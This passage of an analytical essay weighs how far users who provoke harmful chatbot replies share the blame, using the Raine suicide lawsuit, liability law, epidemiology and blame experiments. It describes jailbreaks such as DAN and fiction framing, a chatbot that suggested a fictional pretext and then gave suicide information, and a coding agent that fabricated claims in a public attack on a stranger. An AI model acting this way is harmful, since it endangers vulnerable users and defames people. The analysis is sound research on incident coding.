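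But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses resolution when events are rare enough. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had gone to one model and each had produced one clean reply, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 430,000. Such a test would have about an 88% chance of missing a threat that appears once in ten million replies, so the provider would probably have to search its logs for the threat after release.

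## How liability law treats a user who provoked the harm

Product liability law decides when a manufacturer must pay for harm its product causes, and foreseeability matters a great deal in those decisions. A company that can estimate how often its model will give a harmful reply will find it hard to call that reply unforeseeable. Courts have long dealt with cases in which drivers didn't wear seat belts or workers removed the guard from a machine, and families in California now want them to apply the same rules to ChatGPT.

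### The Raine family's claims

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after seven months of regular conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed later that year, makes seven claims. Two, for defective design and failure to warn, rest on strict liability, so the family must show that the product was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. Two more make the same allegations as negligence, which does require carelessness. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and what Adam suffered before he died.

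Under the California rule that the lawyers cite, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, or if the product is less safe than ordinary buyers would expect in any use that the maker intended or could reasonably have foreseen. The family argues that the design is defective on both grounds.

The lawyers rely heavily on OpenAI's own records to show that the company could have foreseen the danger. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory included his age. They also allege that OpenAI had replaced a rule to refuse any discussion of self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation. They date the end of the refusal rule to May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another, which matters because Adam began using ChatGPT regularly between those dates. OpenAI's records should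 confirm or refute most of these allegations.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm, "in whole or in part". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the passage.

A company can argue that the user caused the harm in whole or in part, and these are two different defences. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse defeats a claim entirely only if the company proves that the use was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should therefore count as the sole cause. If the user's conduct was only part of the cause, the company can argue comparative fault, which reduces the award.

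OpenAI also pointed out that its terms prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. Companies tend to ban what they expect some people to do, so the ban is, if anything, evidence that OpenAI foresaw such requests. Another clause it cited has users agree not to rely on output as their only source of truth. That clause concerns errors, and the family's main complaint is not that ChatGPT got its facts wrong. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

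OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. A coder should separate the question of what would have happened anyway from whether Adam provoked the replies. The number of referrals is compatible with the family's account, in which ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and then continued the discussion.

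### A request framed as fiction

The exchange that is hardest to classify took place in March 2025. According to the complaint, ChatGPT answered a question from Adam about suicide and added that it could help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". It also offered support if his reasons were personal. When he asked something more specific, ChatGPT gave crisis resources instead of answering. Adam replied that he was building a character, and ChatGPT then answered the question.

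On this account, ChatGPT offered the fictional framing and Adam used it two messages later. His parents' lawyers conclude that the product taught him how to get around its safeguards. That is a fair reading of these messages, but the claim would fail if Adam had presented such questions as fiction before ChatGPT mentioned it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that "require more context". The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 the family chose to keep only some of them sealed.

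Whether the framing should count against Adam depends partly on what he had already told ChatGPT. He gave what looks like a false reason after a refusal, and a chatbot that helps novelists has to take some people at their word. The reply would be easier to defend if a stranger with no history had sent the same few messages. But the complaint quotes messages from earlier that month in which Adam said he often fantasised about killing himself, and the chatbot's own offer allowed for the possibility that he was asking for himself.

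OpenAI had also known since the DAN prompts that people use role-play to get past refusals, so the framing was foreseeable even if Adam thought of it without help. A coder should record the framing because it is part of how the safeguard failed, but it is a weak reason for reducing OpenAI's share. The entry should also give the order of events, because a reader who saw only the word "jailbreak" would not learn that ChatGPT first refused and then made the suggestion.

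### Where the cases stand in December 2026

No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence, more than fifteen months after the Raines sued. In February, Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026) coordinated their case with eleven others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order also paused all twelve cases until the group had a trial judge. By 1 December the group had 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case strict product liability would not apply and the families would be left with claims such as negligence.

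When lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs asked for coordination, they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, but the users' conduct differs. One suit filed in October 2026 concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who mentioned that he was reading a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. His family alleges that ChatGPT then took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas unprompted. If the logs confirm this, ChatGPT's persona drifted early in his conversations without any request from him, and a misuse defence would have little support for that part.

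Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as false claims of safety, especially to parents. The suits bear on the misuse defence mostly indirectly. If a company advertised a product as safe for children when it was not, the claim was false whatever a child typed. The states also complain that some guardrails are easy to circumvent, so the fact that a user got round one becomes evidence against OpenAI. In a private suit, a jury could accept that argument and still find that a particular user was partly at fault.

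### Comparative fault in American law

California's Supreme Court extended comparative fault to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). A driver had died after his car door came open in a crash, and there was evidence that he had been drinking and wasn't wearing his seat belt. The court allowed a jury to reduce the award by the share of the harm due to the driver's own carelessness, but the manufacturer still had to pay for its share if the door latch was defective.

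Suppose a jury values a user's injury at $1 million and puts the user's fault at 30%. In California, the company pays $700,000. If the user's fault is 60%, it pays $400,000. In many other states, the user would get nothing at 60%, because those states bar negligence recovery for people who were mostly at fault. A few states bar it for anyone who was at fault at all.

The standard of care also depends on the user. A jury would compare Adam Raine's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of his age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. Any fault it found would reduce his parents' award for wrongful death as well. Coding schemes don't adjust for the user in this way. In MIT's taxonomy, "Human" and "Intentional" apply in the same way to a teenager in distress and to a professional tester.

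The law on defective design offers coders more than these percentages do. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists factors that product liability law already evaluates, including warnings, defaults, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. A coder could check each of these without deciding who was to blame. The Raine complaint, for example, identifies a specific alternative. ChatGPT refused outright to reproduce copyrighted material such as song lyrics, so the lawyers argue that OpenAI could have kept a firm refusal for suicide too. The comparison is imperfect, since a person in crisis may be worse off if the chatbot simply stops answering.

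### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse before release. The concept therefore serves mainly to prevent harm, and the Act does not use it to divide blame afterwards.

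The definition depends on an intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works for a tool that screens job applications. A general chatbot is meant to answer questions, write stories and keep people company, so it is much harder to say which uses fall outside its purpose. A coder can avoid this by asking whether the provider should have expected the request, whatever it intended the product for. The answer can change over time. A DAN prompt could plausibly have surprised OpenAI in mid-December 2022, but not two months later.

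The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention the user's conduct. It covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A provoked reply that led to a death would therefore qualify, while the unprovoked Yuanbao insult would not. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents.

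The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, governs compensation for harm from products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, which settles for the EU much of the argument now before the court in San Francisco. But its preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books. A provider might argue that a chatbot's harmful words are information too, although the families' complaint about ChatGPT concerns the chatbot's design as well as its words.

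Courts applying the directive must consider the "reasonably foreseeable use of the product" when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, this includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", for example by children or by a machine operator who loses concentration. Under that wording, a teenager who tells a chatbot that a question is for a story is probably a foreseeable user, but someone who spends a week building a new jailbreak may not be.

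Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if both a defect and the injured person's fault caused the damage. The directive sets no percentages for the reduction. It bars companies from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract. Terms of use could therefore be evidence of what the user knew, but could not by themselves excuse the provider.

The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. Kevin Roose's trouble sleeping after talking to Sydney would not qualify, though it is a good reason to record the conversation.

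### Simple prompts and song lyrics in Munich

A German copyright case dealt more directly with who is responsible for a reply that a user asked for. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that users produce the outputs and should be responsible for them, because ChatGPT generates outputs only in response to prompts.

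On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court rejected the argument that users were liable for song lyrics that OpenAI's models produced in response to their prompts. The prompts were simple, such as a request for the words of a named song. OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, built the models and was responsible for their memorising the text. The court concluded that the models had decisively influenced the outputs and that OpenAI was liable. The judgment was open to appeal.

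The Munich court's reasoning is closer to a coder's question about mechanism than comparative fault is, because it considers where the content of the reply came from. The model produced the lyrics when users gave it a song title. By the same test, the user who asked Grok "Who is this lady?" contributed almost nothing to its remark about her surname, while the user who gave Grok two offensive names to choose from contributed a good deal. The ruling doesn't establish that providers are liable for every output. A user who pasted in most of a song and asked for the last line would contribute more to the result, and a long DAN prompt specifies far more of the reply than a song title does.

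This test is also unusually easy to apply in copyright cases. Anyone can compare the output with the original lyrics, and a close match over many lines shows that the model had memorised them. A threat or an insult usually has no original to compare it with, so a coder has to rely on the model's replies to ordinary messages instead.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A jury's percentages of fault must add up to 100 because they divide a sum of money, but the contributions of different causes need not, as the hypothetical rates of hateful replies showed in the discussion of Grok. Engineers would therefore learn little about either the user's or the company's contribution from a record that assigned 30% to the user and 70% to the company.

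Courts must also decide cases on incomplete evidence. Under the new directive, a court will presume that a product was defective if the company fails to obey an order to disclose relevant evidence. This sensibly stops companies from benefiting by withholding their logs. But a coder who reads "defective" in a judgment should check whether the court established the defect or presumed it, and should record the cause as unknown if the court presumed it. Cases that settle may produce no finding.

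The categories used to code AI incidents also do not match those in liability law. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. "AI" is the most common entry for the entity in MIT's taxonomy, but that entry would not identify who should pay in a California court.

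The rules differ most when the person who typed the messages is not the person who was harmed. In August 2025 a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports allegations that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate and hers are suing OpenAI in separate cases. His conduct can reduce what his estate receives, but his mother typed none of the messages, so she has no such conduct to count against her estate. The table shows how much the rules depend on whether the user and the victim are the same person.

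| Rule | If the user is the injured person | If the user injures someone else |
|---|---|---|
| California's misuse defence | Defeats the claim only if the use was unforeseeable and the sole cause | The same |
| California's comparative fault | The user's percentage comes off the award | The company can owe all of the financial losses, but only its own percentage of the other losses |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A court may reduce or refuse compensation | The company owes the victim the full amount, even though the user contributed |

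OpenAI's defences are different in three Florida suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, where the plaintiffs were not the ones using the chatbot. The company makes two arguments, neither of which concerns the victims' conduct. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

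A coder who borrows liability law's idea of the injured user's fault should first record whether the user was the person injured. In the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the coding agent's owner wrote at least part of its combative character file, while Shambaugh only closed a request. The owner's role helps explain the attack but is no reason to treat the harm to Shambaugh as less serious.

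## How much should elicitation reduce attribution to the system?

Users contribute to incidents in several ways, and a user who contributes a lot in one way may contribute very little in another. This makes it hard to code incidents the way a court can reduce an injured user's award, by estimating the user's contribution as a single percentage and attributing the rest to the system.

### Ten episodes compared

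Roose's conversation has two rows in the table because his part in it changed so much. The entries for Adam Raine are based on his family's complaint, which OpenAI disputes. An ordinary user here means someone who makes a normal request and doesn't want to provoke the model.

| Episode | What the user asked for | Did the output go beyond it? | Did it persist after the user withdrew? | Could an ordinary user meet it? | Who suffered harm? | How complete is the record? |
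|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan, 2024 | A character without rules | Yes, in asking for card details | No withdrawal reported | Unlikely | Nobody clearly | One reporter's account |
| Roose, shadow self | A dark character with no filter | Hardly | He never withdrew; the chatbot asked him to stop | Only by asking for something similar | Nobody clearly | Almost the full log |
| Roose, love | Friendship and a secret | Yes | Yes, for up to twelve replies | Possibly, in a long personal chat | Roose, who slept badly | Almost the full log |
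| Bing and the Avatar film | Cinema times | Yes | It rejected attempts to calm it | Yes | The user, slightly | Extracts |
| Gemini, 2024 | Help with coursework | Entirely | Unknown; the log ends there | Yes, but very rarely | The student | All visible messages, no settings |
| Coding agent, 2026 | A combative programmer that blogs | Yes, in the personal attack | No clear withdrawal | Yes, as its target | A stranger to the agent | Owner's statement and character file |
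| SupremacyAGI | In words, friendship; in effect, a tyrant | Hardly | Unknown | Unlikely | Nobody clearly | The prompt and selected replies |
| Fraser and Copilot | No emojis; an answer about suicide | Yes | It kept using emojis | Partly | Nobody reported | Published in full, but press accounts leave the order unclear |
| Grok, July 2025 | Anything from a name to open hatred | Yes, after neutral questions | It continued after admitting a mistake | Yes | Jewish people and named individuals | Selected screenshots; many posts deleted |
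| Adam Raine | Information about suicide, partly as fiction | Disputed | No clear withdrawal alleged | Yes | Adam, who died | Transcripts with the court, some sealed |

A contrived conversation can still expose a fault that matters to ordinary users, as Fraser's did when Copilot answered a question about suicide cruelly.

A reply that continues the behavior after a clear request to stop is some of the best evidence that the user did not want it, but often the user leaves or the log stops before coders can see whether the behavior persisted.

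### Does elicited output belong to the user?

A person who types a libel into a word processor is the libel's author, and nobody would record an incident against the word processor. By the same reasoning, people who paste in a DAN prompt are responsible for DAN's replies, because they chose the character and sometimes specified how often it should swear. McGregor gives this view some technical support when he writes that "Mr. Roose's messages are programming Sydney's identity", although he does not blame Roose for the result.

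The comparison with a word processor fails because a chatbot supplies most of the words and sometimes the ideas. Chatbots also respond differently to similar requests. Gemini never broke character when the reporter tried to turn it into Dan, so the user's words can't fully explain why ChatGPT did.

Defenders of this view can respond by attributing to users only the output that matches what they asked for. Coders would then attribute the speech about wanting to be free and powerful to Roose, but not the system's insistence that he didn't love his wife. This narrower view is much better, and coders can apply it by comparing the request with the reply.

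Even a perfect match between request and reply shows only who chose the content, not whether the system should have complied. When people asked Grok for violent sexual stories about a real man, the stories matched the request, but the man had not asked for them. The users were at fault, and Grok should also have refused.

### If every reply is role-play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot is always playing a part, even when it is being a polite assistant, and that "it is role-play all the way down". This account seems to remove the contrast between elicited and spontaneous behaviour.

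On their account, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. The model doesn't choose one and stick to it. Their example is the game of 20 questions, in which a chatbot told to think of an object doesn't pick one. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

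If this is right, Sydney had no real self that could break down, and the helpful search assistant was another role. Users can change the role "deliberately or unwittingly", so even Roose's protests might have helped change it. Shanahan and colleagues mention the love triangle as a familiar plot that could lead a chatbot to play the rejected lover. Roose supplied the third person when he objected that he was married, but by then the chatbot had been talking about love for nine replies.

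Shanahan and colleagues' account is probably right about how the model produces the text, but coders can still draw the distinction they need between personas that users elicit and breakdowns that occur spontaneously. The account focuses on the base model, before post-training. The provider then chooses the default character and influences how easily the model leaves it.

*The Assistant Axis* supports both halves of this reply. The main direction that separates the characters in Gemma was already present in its base version. When the researchers pushed base models towards the assistant end of this direction, the models more often described their purpose in terms that therapists and consultants use. So the assistant is partly built from characters the model had already learned. Later training moves a model towards that end but "only loosely tethers" it there, and the models drifted away in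 therapy-like conversations without a jailbreak.

A provider that sells a helpful assistant is responsible for how reliably the model plays one. How often the product abandons that role in response to ordinary messages is a measurable property of the product, whether or not the role is "real". Shanahan and colleagues concede something similar when they write that, where role-play has real effects, the difference between an agent that plays at acting for itself and one that really does so "starts to look a little moot".

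They deny that the base model has any true voice, so on their account a hostile reply is not evidence of what the model "really" thinks. A coder should therefore record which character appeared and what came before it, and leave out claims about the model's hidden nature.

### Does elicitation ever excuse the system?

Some people would ignore elicitation entirely. They would argue that a system is defective if users can talk it into causing harm, just as a lock that opens with a hairpin is defective no matter who opens it. Providers partly accept this when they pay people to find universal jailbreaks of their biological safeguards, and since the DAN prompts they have had good reason to expect such attempts.

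UK government testers bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined. If that makes all of them defective, the label no longer distinguishes a chatbot that resists hours of expert work from one that tells a student doing coursework to die. Treating every bypass as a defect also overlooks the harmless requests that stricter safeguards might block, because DAN prompts resemble the requests people make for games and stories.

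One answer is to judge a system against what its provider could reasonably have achieved, as the law on defective design does. A chatbot is then defective if it gives in to requests that comparable products resist, or to requests that could cause harm so grave that even an expert user should not succeed. This standard is sensible, and it brings the user's effort back into the record, because a coder can't describe how strong a safeguard was without describing what it took to defeat it. The coder records that effort to measure the safeguard, and it doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility.

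Nobody can calculate from incident databases alone how often safeguards work. Atherton and McGregor do not usually count an event as near harm if a built-in safeguard contained it, so a jailbreak attempt that the model refuses normally leaves no record. The elicited replies in the database therefore come mostly from cases where safeguards failed.

### Attribution by degrees

One compromise is to reduce the system's share gradually as the user's intent and effort increase. A user who spends a week building a jailbreak to commit fraud would receive most of the attribution, and a user who asks for a soup recipe would receive none. American juries already divide fault roughly this way.

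Experiments suggest that many people's intuitions agree with this. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked about 160 people to judge a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Each person read one of three versions and rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
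|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money; the AI decides to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame fell sharply when the AI chose the criminal method, but hardly changed when the AI chose the goal as well. This looks more like a threshold than a gradual decline, though an experiment with only three versions can't show the whole pattern. Blame seems to have depended on whether the user had specified the harmful act. That favours comparing the request with the output over estimating the user's overall contribution.

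A user's intent and effort can also vary independently. Pasting in a DAN prompt is deliberate but takes seconds. Roose worked hard to elicit the shadow self, then received declarations of love that he had not tried to elicit. A person in distress may write to a chatbot for months without intending harm to anyone else. A single scale would have to combine intent and effort into one number, and coders would have no obvious way to weigh them.

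Coders often cannot see the user's intent either. Carro and Lagnado note that a person who orders an AI to hack a bank might be running a security exercise, a possibility their experiments did not test. Hoffmann assumes, in uncertain cases, that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. The same default would be suitable for judging users' intent.

Supporters of graded attribution can answer that a rough scale is better than none, and that coders could record the user's intent and effort separately before combining them. Recording them separately is a good idea, but combining them into a user's share of attribution and subtracting that from the system's share is much harder to defend. The reasons are easiest to see with numbers.

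### Subtracting the user's share

Epidemiologists use a measure called the attributable fraction to estimate how much of a disease is due to an exposure such as smoking. Among exposed people it is

$$\frac{P_1 - P_0}{P_1}$$

where $P_1$ is the risk with the exposure and $P_0$ the risk without it. If the exposure is a jailbreak and the disease is a harmful reply, the fraction looks like exactly the user's share that a coder would want to subtract.

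The jailbreak tests in *The Assistant Axis* provide figures to try. The least favourable choice for the claim that prompts matter is the lowest rate of harmful replies with a jailbreak among the three models, 65.3%, and the highest without one, 4.5%:

$$\frac{65.3 - 4.5}{65.3} \approx 0.93$$

About 93% of the harmful replies were therefore due to the prompt. Activation capping removed nearly 60% of the harmful replies to such prompts, so by the same logic nearly 60% were due to the absence of that safeguard. The two shares add up to about 153%, so the system's share can't be found by subtracting the prompt's share from 100%. That would give 7%, which is more than eight times too small.

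The extra comes from counting some replies twice, because either change would have prevented them. In 1,000 attempts at these rates, 653 replies would be harmful. Removing the jailbreak would prevent 608 of them, and adding the cap would prevent about 390. Together these exceed 653, so at least 345 replies must be counted twice, as long as neither change produces new harmful replies. Those replies needed both a jailbreak and a model without the cap, so they count in full toward both causes.

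These figures are only illustrative. The two rates may come from different models, and the researchers reported capping for only two of the three. A language model judged which replies were harmful, though it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

The reasoning itself is well established. *Educational note* dates Kenneth Rothman's model of component causes to 1976. In this model, a disease occurs when a set of causes is complete, and each cause in the set is necessary for that set to work. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give invented rates of head and neck cancer for people who smoke, drink, do both or do neither:

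| | Does not drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. Without smoking there would be 3, so 75% of the cases are due to smoking. Without alcohol there would be 4, so 67% are due to alcohol. The percentages add up to more than 100% because cases that needed both causes are counted twice. With more causes the total could keep growing, and Rothman and Greenland conclude that it "has no upper limit".

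They also describe a trait called yellow shanks, which appears only in certain strains of fowl and only if the birds eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds white corn, will think it comes from the diet. Chatbot testers can make the same mistake. A tester who sends one jailbreak to five products will attribute differences in the responses to the product, while one who sends five prompts to a single product will attribute them to the prompt.

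The fraction has other weaknesses as a measure of blame. A model that gave harmful replies to 6.53% of jailbreaks and 0.45% of plain questions would also have a fraction of 93%, although it would be ten times safer. The fraction also depends on how the exposure is defined. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that being over 15 could count as a risk factor for breast cancer with a fraction of 100%, which is no help in understanding the cause. Defining the exposure as any user input has the same defect.

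Levine mainly argues that the fraction is of little use for prevention unless someone can name an intervention that would remove the excess risk and change nothing else. Providers cannot stop people from writing jailbreaks, but they can filter them, train the model to refuse, or cap its activations. If a calculation assigns 93% to the prompt, people may therefore focus on the cause that is harder to change.

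The fraction is still useful for the narrower question of whether the request made a difference. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it is about 99% for fraud and below zero for political lobbying. Neither figure measures how much fault remains with the system.

### What people do with blame meant for the AI

A coder who enters "AI" as the main cause may expect readers to connect the AI with the company responsible. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign blame they had placed on an AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintentional harm and divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI. The participants then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

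Of the participants who passed the attention checks, 36% had blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases. In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed it, some of that blame went to the user or the victim the second time, rather than all of it going to the company. Much of this could result from dividing the AI's blame among the others in proportion to their original shares, which would also give the user and victim more. But in 26 of 95 answers, the user and victim received more than a proportional split would explain.

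One participant judged a case about a leaked manuscript and at first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the participant could no longer blame the AI, the shares became 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. The company's share fell even though it had deployed the AI.

Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since Nguyen and colleagues wrote two of the four cases so that the company had no causal role. None of the cases involved a user who meant harm. Still, the results suggest that recording "AI" as the only entry is risky. In many chatbot incidents the user is also the victim, so blame shifted away from the company can fall on that person in either role.

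Carro and Lagnado found a different effect when they added the developer to their bank story. Ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had asked only for money, while ratings of the AI barely changed. They also compared the same criminal order given by a person and by an AI, and the person's blame rating was 87 while the AI's was 57. Coders may share this tendency to judge people more harshly, so they should be careful about entering "Human" just because a person's messages are easy to find in the log.

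### Separate fields for the request and the fault

The remaining option is to record the user's elicitation and the system's fault in separate fields, so that a high rating on one doesn't lower the other. A DAN reply that helps with fraud could then be coded as involving both a deliberate request and a serious safeguard failure. The component-cause model supports this directly. So does Hoffmann's distinction between harm by design and misuse, which Hoffmann draws because preventing each requires action against a different party.

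Recording several fields per incident may seem to avoid the question. Policymakers want to know whether users or systems cause most incidents, and a table of those fields doesn't show that. More fields also mean more work and more disagreement among coders, who already agree less about how systems fail than about what harm they cause.

Even on separate scales, how people judge the system may affect how they judge the user. Carro and Lagnado told some participants that the AI consisted of a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. In the version where the user had only asked for money, this cut the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Describing the system in more detail seems to have made the user look less important.

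The best protection is to base the fields on facts that a coder can find in a log, such as whether the user asked for a threat, and to leave overall blame out of them. Anyone who needs a single total can calculate it with a published rule. A researcher counting spontaneous breakdowns could include only entries with no elicitation and a reasonably complete record. A researcher studying weak safeguards would also include the DAN replies. Both could use the same entries, which wouldn't be possible if coders had reduced each event to one main cause.

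Elicitation should reduce attribution to the system almost only for the content the user specified. It should not reduce attribution for anything the system added or kept doing after the user clearly asked it to stop. Even when the system did exactly what the user wanted, a coder still has to decide whether it should have refused, which depends on how serious the harm was and how easily the provider could have expected it. A court dividing damages may go further and reduce what the company pays, but that decision is separate from attribution in incident coding.

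### Seven questions for a coder

1. What did the model's input ask for, and who wrote each part of it?
2. Which parts of the output went beyond the request?
3. Did anyone clearly withdraw the request, and what did the system do next?
4. Do ordinary messages produce the same output, and has anyone tested this?
5. What could the provider or deployer have changed to prevent the harm, and did it know about the weakness?
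6. Who suffered the harm, and did that person write any of the input?
7. Which parts of the input are missing from the record?

Coders could start using these questions without waiting for new taxonomies. Atherton and McGregor allow an optional editor's note for brief clarifications that a later editor could not easily reconstruct, and short answers to the questions would fit there.

Most of these questions are easy to answer for Roose's conversation. The declaration of love went beyond his requests for a shadow self, friendship and a secret, though nobody has tested how often ordinary messages produced it. Microsoft could have limited the length of conversations and extended its filter, which removed three answers about destruction and hacking but no replies about love. Roose both wrote the messages and suffered the harm, and the log is nearly complete.

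Two careful coders could still disagree about when he withdrew. One might choose message 47, where he first says he doesn't believe the chatbot, and count twelve unwanted replies. But in the next message he says "i do like you, as a chatbot", which is not a clear request to stop. Another might choose message 50, where he announces a change of subject, and count nine. Even there he calls the chatbot Sydney and asks how it feels about its new responsibilities, so he is still speaking to the character.

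The strictest starting point for the count is message 52, where the user asked to change the topic because he was getting uncomfortable. The chatbot agreed, then wrote in the same reply that it wanted to talk about love. Counting from there gives seven unwanted replies. All three counts support the conclusion that the behaviour persisted, but coders may still classify it differently. A coder who thinks the user's earlier questions steered the conversation towards intimacy will call it persona drift, while one who gives more weight to his refusals will call it a spontaneous breakdown.

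The case of the coding agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is harder to judge. The agent invented facts about him, which went beyond its combative character file and the instruction to blog, but the owner never clearly withdrew the file or the instruction. Nobody has published a test of the same file with the same task. The owner could have taken the simple precaution of reviewing posts before they appeared. Shambaugh wrote none of the input, and part of the record is missing.

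The coders might disagree about what the owner requested. One could argue that telling an agent to push back and to blog is in effect telling it to criticise people in public, so the owner elicited everything in the hostile post except the false claims. The other could point to the file's rule against being "an asshole" and conclude that the owner had ruled out the whole attack. The first coder might answer that a rule means little if its author never checks whether the agent follows it. Even with a complete record, they would still have to decide how much hostility a general instruction to be combative covers.
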